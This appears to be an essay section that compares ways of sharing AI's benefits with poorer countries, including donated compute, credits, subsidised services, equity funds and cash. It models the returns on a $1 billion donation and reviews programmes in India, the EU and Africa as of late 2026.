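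The first way to share AI's benefits is to share the compute, data, skilled staff and know-how that developers need to build AI. The second is to share access to finished systems. Companies could charge less in poor countries, or governments could subsidise AI services there, much as donors subsidise vaccines through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The third is to share money, through cash payments or a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.

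Compute and cash help different people. Compute goes first to a country's AI developers, and other residents gain only if the developers make something useful. Cash can go straight to poor households, which can spend it on anything. A government that mainly wants to reduce poverty should lean towards cash, while one that wants its own AI industry has more reason to ask for compute.

Compute can reach a country in several ways. A foreign company, a local firm or the government can own a data centre there. Several countries can own one together, or a donor can pay for computing time on machines abroad.

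### What $1 billion would buy

Suppose a donor has $1 billion to spend once, on a country of 20 million people. The comparison below uses the 72-chip rack from earlier sections and makes these assumptions:

- The money buys 222 racks at $4.5 million each, or about 16,000 chips.
- The racks are busy all the time for four years and are then worth nothing.
- Running costs of $190,000 a year per rack go to local firms that import nothing, and nobody else wanted the electricity.
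- If chips stay scarce, a rack rents for $3.3 million a year, half the lowest list price of October 2025. In a glut it rents for $1.5 million, roughly the owner's break-even rent.
- A foreign owner pays the host a 15% tax on a profit of 5% of its costs.
- Shares in AI companies gain 6% a year if chips stay scarce and lose half their value in a glut.
- The totals ignore inflation, interest and construction work, and count gifts of compute or AI services at their market price.

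The assumed rack price of $62,500 a chip is realistic. The European Commission expects a site with 75,000 to 100,000 chips to cost at least €4–5 billion, or very roughly $45,000 to $75,000 a chip.

| Use of the $1 billion | Who owns the asset | Residents' gain over four years if chips stay scarce | Residents' gain in a glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre owned by a foreign company | The company | $0.18 billion | $0.18 billion |
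| Data centre owned by the recipient | The government or a local firm | $2.9 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Pool owned by ten countries | The ten governments | $2.9 billion between them | $1.3 billion between them |
| Credits for compute abroad | Nobody in the country | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Subsidised AI services | Nobody in the country | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Shares in AI companies | A public fund | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
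| Cash | Households | $1 billion ($50 each) | $1 billion ($50 each) |

Paying a foreign company to build is by far the worst use of the money, because the company keeps both the machines and the rent. But a sensible donor would cover only part of the cost. The $180 million gain would justify a $100 million subsidy if the subsidy attracted a site that would otherwise have gone elsewhere and the country had spare power.

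The $2.9 billion figure for a locally owned data centre is implausibly high. If a poor country's government could nearly triple a $1 billion investment in four years, banks would lend it the money and it wouldn't need a donor. Foreign customers may not trust the new operator, and local customers may not need 16,000 chips.

Whether owning racks makes sense depends on how much they are used. To get $1 billion back after running costs, the owner has to rent out the racks 40% of the time at the scarce price and 88% of the time in a glut. The same thresholds apply if the country wants the compute for its own users and could buy credits instead. In the scarce case, $1 billion of credits pays for 76 racks for four years, or about 300 rack-years. The same money would buy 190 racks and run them for four years, or 760 rack-years, but a country that used only 40% of that time would get no more computing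 than it would from the credits. Credits also let users switch to newer chips each year.

Subsidised AI services can reach far more people than a cluster can, but many services could not use as much as $1 billion. The model cost four cents a patient in the Nairobi clinics, and at that price $1 billion would pay for 25 billion consultations. The model is a tiny part of the cost of better care, and most of the money would do more good if spent on clinic staff, software, devices and internet connections.

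Shares can fall in value, but unlike chips they don't wear out. If the fund sold $40 million of shares a year, it would raise almost as much as local suppliers receive from the foreign-owned site ($42 million), and it could keep going for decades if the shares held their value. Dennis and colleagues cite a proposal by Casey, Roy and Rockall (2024) for a public fund whose value would rise with that of AI companies. Such a fund would also work as insurance, because a country whose call centres lose business to AI would own an asset that tends to gain value when that happens. The country would still be buying shares at prices that already reflect expectations of enormous profits.

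The options also differ in who can use the compute and in what happens if a foreign government or supplier cuts the country off.

| Use of the $1 billion | Who can use it | If supply is cut |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre owned by a foreign company | Whoever pays most, unless a contract reserves time for residents | The operator may have to obey its own government and stop |
| Data centre owned by the recipient | Whoever the owner chooses | The machines keep running, but new chips, parts and software updates stop |
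| Pool owned by ten countries | Members, under agreed rules | As above, and nine members also depend on the host |
| Credits for compute abroad | Projects that the donor or government approves | Access ends at once |
| Subsidised AI services | Anyone with a device and a connection | Access ends at once |
| Shares in AI companies | Nobody, since shares pay money rather than compute | Payments continue unless a government freezes the shares |
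| Cash | Anyone, for anything | Money already paid out is safe, but later payments can stop |

### Why a country might insist on the machines

On these figures, a poor country with few AI developers should usually prefer money or services to a data centre. The best argument for choosing the data centre is that the country may never get the money.

Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* argues that data centres and labs work best in clusters, so Europe would get more from its compute by putting most of it in one or two places and sharing some of the profit with everybody else. In the United States this sharing happens automatically, because Alabama benefits from the federal taxes that California's companies and workers pay. The EU's budget is slightly over 1% of its GDP, so if an AI cluster raised France's income by €1 billion, the EU would collect around €10 million more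 to spread over 27 countries. The US government collects about 17% of GDP, so it would take around $170 million from a $1 billion gain. By this argument, a member state that wants a share does better to have part of the industry on its own soil, even if the industry as a whole works less well.

The EU's rules for AI gigafactories, its planned large AI data centres, fit this account. According to EuroHPC JU, the joint body that runs Europe's public supercomputers, a member state's funding commitment supports a gigafactory in its own territory. The essay describes 12 gigafactories in 12 countries, which overstates how widely the EU had spread them. The EU later invited bids for up to seven and had chosen none by early December 2026.

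Poor countries have even less reason than Cyprus or Latvia to expect a transfer. The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD donors exceeded that in 2023. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point to similar promises in the past. Countries that supplied genetic samples for research have usually not received the resulting medical products, and poorer countries have gained little from space technology despite the UN's call to explore space for everyone's benefit. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect AI benefit sharing to become another contest for influence between the United States and China.

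Voluntary promises by companies have also been fragile. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, an AI company would commit to donating part of its profits if they reached an extreme level, such as a sizeable fraction of world output. OpenAI made a similar commitment by capping investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received shares instead.

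The weak point in the Silicon Continent argument is that it equates hosting data centres with owning a share of them. A government that hosts a foreign company's machines gets little of the income, as the first row of the table shows, while a government that owns shares in a data centre in Finland gets income without hosting any machines. EU countries could buy stakes in one large site and rely on the EU's courts to protect them, but they wouldn't get the local tax revenue or work. Silicon Continent reports that Loudoun County collects ten dollars in tax for each dollar it spends on services for data centres, but a host gets a return like that only if it taxes the equipment.

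Outside the EU, the argument for possession is stronger because foreign courts offer less protection. Western governments froze around $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, and they could freeze a fund's shares in the same way. Servers in a country's own building are harder to freeze, although the country has to replace them within a few years.

Two other arguments for placing compute don't depend on money. Local machines can keep essential services running if a country loses access to compute abroad. This takes tens of racks rather than hundreds. People can also learn by operating a cluster, such as how to buy chips, keep them cool and repair a network. But skills in training and adapting models are probably worth more to most countries, and people can learn those on chips rented abroad.

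### Idle chips, diverted power and security

Critics of placing compute first object that small clusters train models too slowly. If ten countries each took $100 million of the budget, each would own about 1,600 chips. A training run that took a month on 16,000 chips would take at least ten months on 1,600, and by then the chips would have used up a fifth of their working life. A small cluster can still adapt and run open-weight models, but a country that only wants to do that may not need to own a machine at all.

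Spreading sites out costs less in electricity than one might expect. Silicon Continent lists business power prices from 8 cents a kilowatt-hour in Finland to 25 cents in Cyprus. At 1.5 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, that difference adds about 25 cents to a GPU-hour that costs around $2. The greater loss comes from clusters that are too small for large training runs and too big for nearby customers.

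A regional pool keeps the machines together and can serve users in several countries, so they should stand idle less often. Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, favour pools but warn that they are not automatically cheaper or safer, since they add legal complexity and new ways to get locked in. The members have to agree whose law applies, who can enter the building and how a country can leave. Li and Mueller also describe digital embassies, such as Estonia's in Luxembourg, which let a country keep data, and increasingly run computing, abroad under agreed legal protections.

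The sharpest objection in poor countries is about electricity. The 222 racks would draw about 33 megawatts, or 290 million kilowatt-hours a year. At a guessed 500 kilowatt-hours a year for each newly connected household, that would supply about 580,000 homes. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, note that 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity and argue that each megawatt a data centre uses is one that homes and hospitals can't.

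A data centre takes power from homes only where power is scarce. Many homes lack power because nobody has built a line to them, and a data centre that pays its bills could help finance a new plant. Kenya, where Syed and colleagues find the lowest environmental impact of their cases, is a better place to build one than Bangladesh, where power rationing is common and more than a fifth of the land floods in an average year. They estimate that a cluster of 1,024 chips would cause 14,330 tons of carbon dioxide a year on Bangladesh's grid, 1,964 tons on Kenya's and 412 tons on Sweden's. Giving Bangladesh credits for compute in Sweden would put no load on its own grid and cause far less carbon dioxide.

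Donors and recipients have conflicting security interests. Dennis and colleagues worry that shared compute could help people build dangerous systems, or could push more developers into a race in which they skimp on safety. Cloud credits are safer for the donor because the provider can check what its customers are running and end their access, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has crossed a border. But that control also makes credits insecure for the recipient. Monitoring devices inside donated chips would be a compromise, but a foreign government could still use them to watch, and perhaps limit, what the country does. Dennis and colleagues compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made the world safer but left a lasting grievance among the countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

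These worries apply much less to 1,600 chips than to 100,000. A small cluster running medical or language models is unlikely to threaten anybody, so donors have little reason to attach heavy conditions to it.

### What programmes had delivered by late 2026

India has run the largest experiment for which there are figures. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.1 billion), close to the budget in the table, though that covers much more than chips. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, puts the compute share at over 40%. The government doesn't own most of the machines. It invites private companies to bid to supply GPU time and subsidises the time approved Indian users buy. By August 2026 the scheme had more than 38,000 GPUs, available at about 65 rupees (70 cents) an hour.

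The scheme has produced language models from the start-up Sarvam, a speech model from Gnani.AI and 20 AI tools in use in public institutions, according to a government reply to parliament reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). However, use of the chips looks low. The government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which 38,000 chips can supply in about ten days. That figure counts approved hours rather than measured use and may leave out the teams building large models, so the true utilisation rate is unknown.

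Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to let the suppliers sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. Since many of the suppliers are Indian, including companies in the Tata and Reliance groups, much of the profit would stay in India, but the chips would no longer be reserved for Indian developers. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that India's AI builders were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be true if start-ups need newer chips, or more of them at once, than the scheme offers.

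The latest bidding round moves the risk of idle chips to taxpayers. The government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and allocate it as people apply. At the average price in earlier rounds, 115 rupees an hour, all of that time would cost about 5,000 crore rupees, close to half of the mission's whole budget. By the fifth year the chips will be old. Sahdev argues that compute would have become cheaper without India's help, and that the money would do more good if spent on data in India's many languages.

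India is also trying a small version of the equity route. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the state will receive shares in return for subsidised compute. At the company's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Sarvam has since begun to sell access to open-weight models, some of them Chinese. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, see this as a sign that India backs selected companies without building the industry around them. Sarvam's move also suggests that running other companies' models may be more profitable than training one's own. If so, a stake in the company gives taxpayers a more flexible return than a promise about its models.

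The EU's gigafactories had delivered no compute by late 2026. On 30 July, the Commission opened bidding for four sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000. The advertised total is €30 billion, but according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the only firm EU money is about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived when the EU first extended the deadline. Bidding for one group of sites closed on 3 December. EuroHPC JU (2026) moved the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their contributions. According to Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, the winners have 18 months from signing to start operating, so most sites will probably not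 run before the second half of 2028.

The EU has designed its support for AI gigafactories so that it partly avoids paying for machines nobody uses. It promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which member states must at least match, but it won't pay for construction. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) doubts that European customers will fill the remaining capacity. The tender lets hyperscalers be large early customers and exempts the services they run from some of the sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory in Europe could therefore end up serving Amazon's customers under terms that Amazon sets.

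One bid combines pooling with the scattering of sites that Silicon Continent criticises. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia, Telia and three other companies to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single facility, offering customers one service. This should work well for many small jobs, but a training run split between sites across the Baltic would be harder to run efficiently.

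In Africa and at the United Nations, pledges to fund computing are much easier to find than installed machines. Syed and colleagues report that 49 African countries endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund in the Kigali Declaration. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to build AI skills, data and computing in developing countries. If all of that money went to racks, it would buy about 48,000 chips, roughly half the number in one large gigafactory. A $300 million investment by the US government's development-finance agency in the company Africa Data Centres did create 31.3 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs, or $3 million per job. That capacity may be useful to African firms, but nobody has published how much of it they use.

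### Which route suits which country

Hosting a foreign company's data centre suits a country that has electricity with no other buyers and can tax the equipment, as long as any subsidy costs less than the local income and tax revenue the site brings in.

Owning a cluster makes sense for a country that already has customers, or at least signed contracts for around half the capacity, as well as engineers, steady electricity and a reliable licence to import chips. India has most of these but still has trouble finding users.

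A regional compute pool suits neighbours that trust one another and could not each keep their own cluster busy. They need compatible data laws and a written rule for who gets the machines in a crisis. They also need to share the local gains, for example by having the host country pay a larger part of the cost.

Credits suit countries whose researchers and start-ups have an uneven need for compute and whose data can legally leave the country. They are also a cheap way to test demand before anyone builds a data centre.

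Subsidised access to AI systems suits countries with phones, internet connections and trained staff, but where people can't afford the systems. It works only in languages that the models handle well. Dennis and colleagues cite a study in which 47% of city residents and 12% of rural residents in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access. For the rural majority in such places, spending on electricity and networks has to come before subsidised access.

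Buying shares in AI companies suits a country whose exports AI threatens and that can keep the money invested for ten years or more. The country needs a fund that politicians can't raid, and it should spread the money across chip makers, cloud companies and labs, because nobody yet knows which of them will keep the profits.

Cash suits the poorest countries, particularly those with weak grids and few AI developers, as long as a payment system such as mobile money can reach people directly. Residents who want AI can then buy it.
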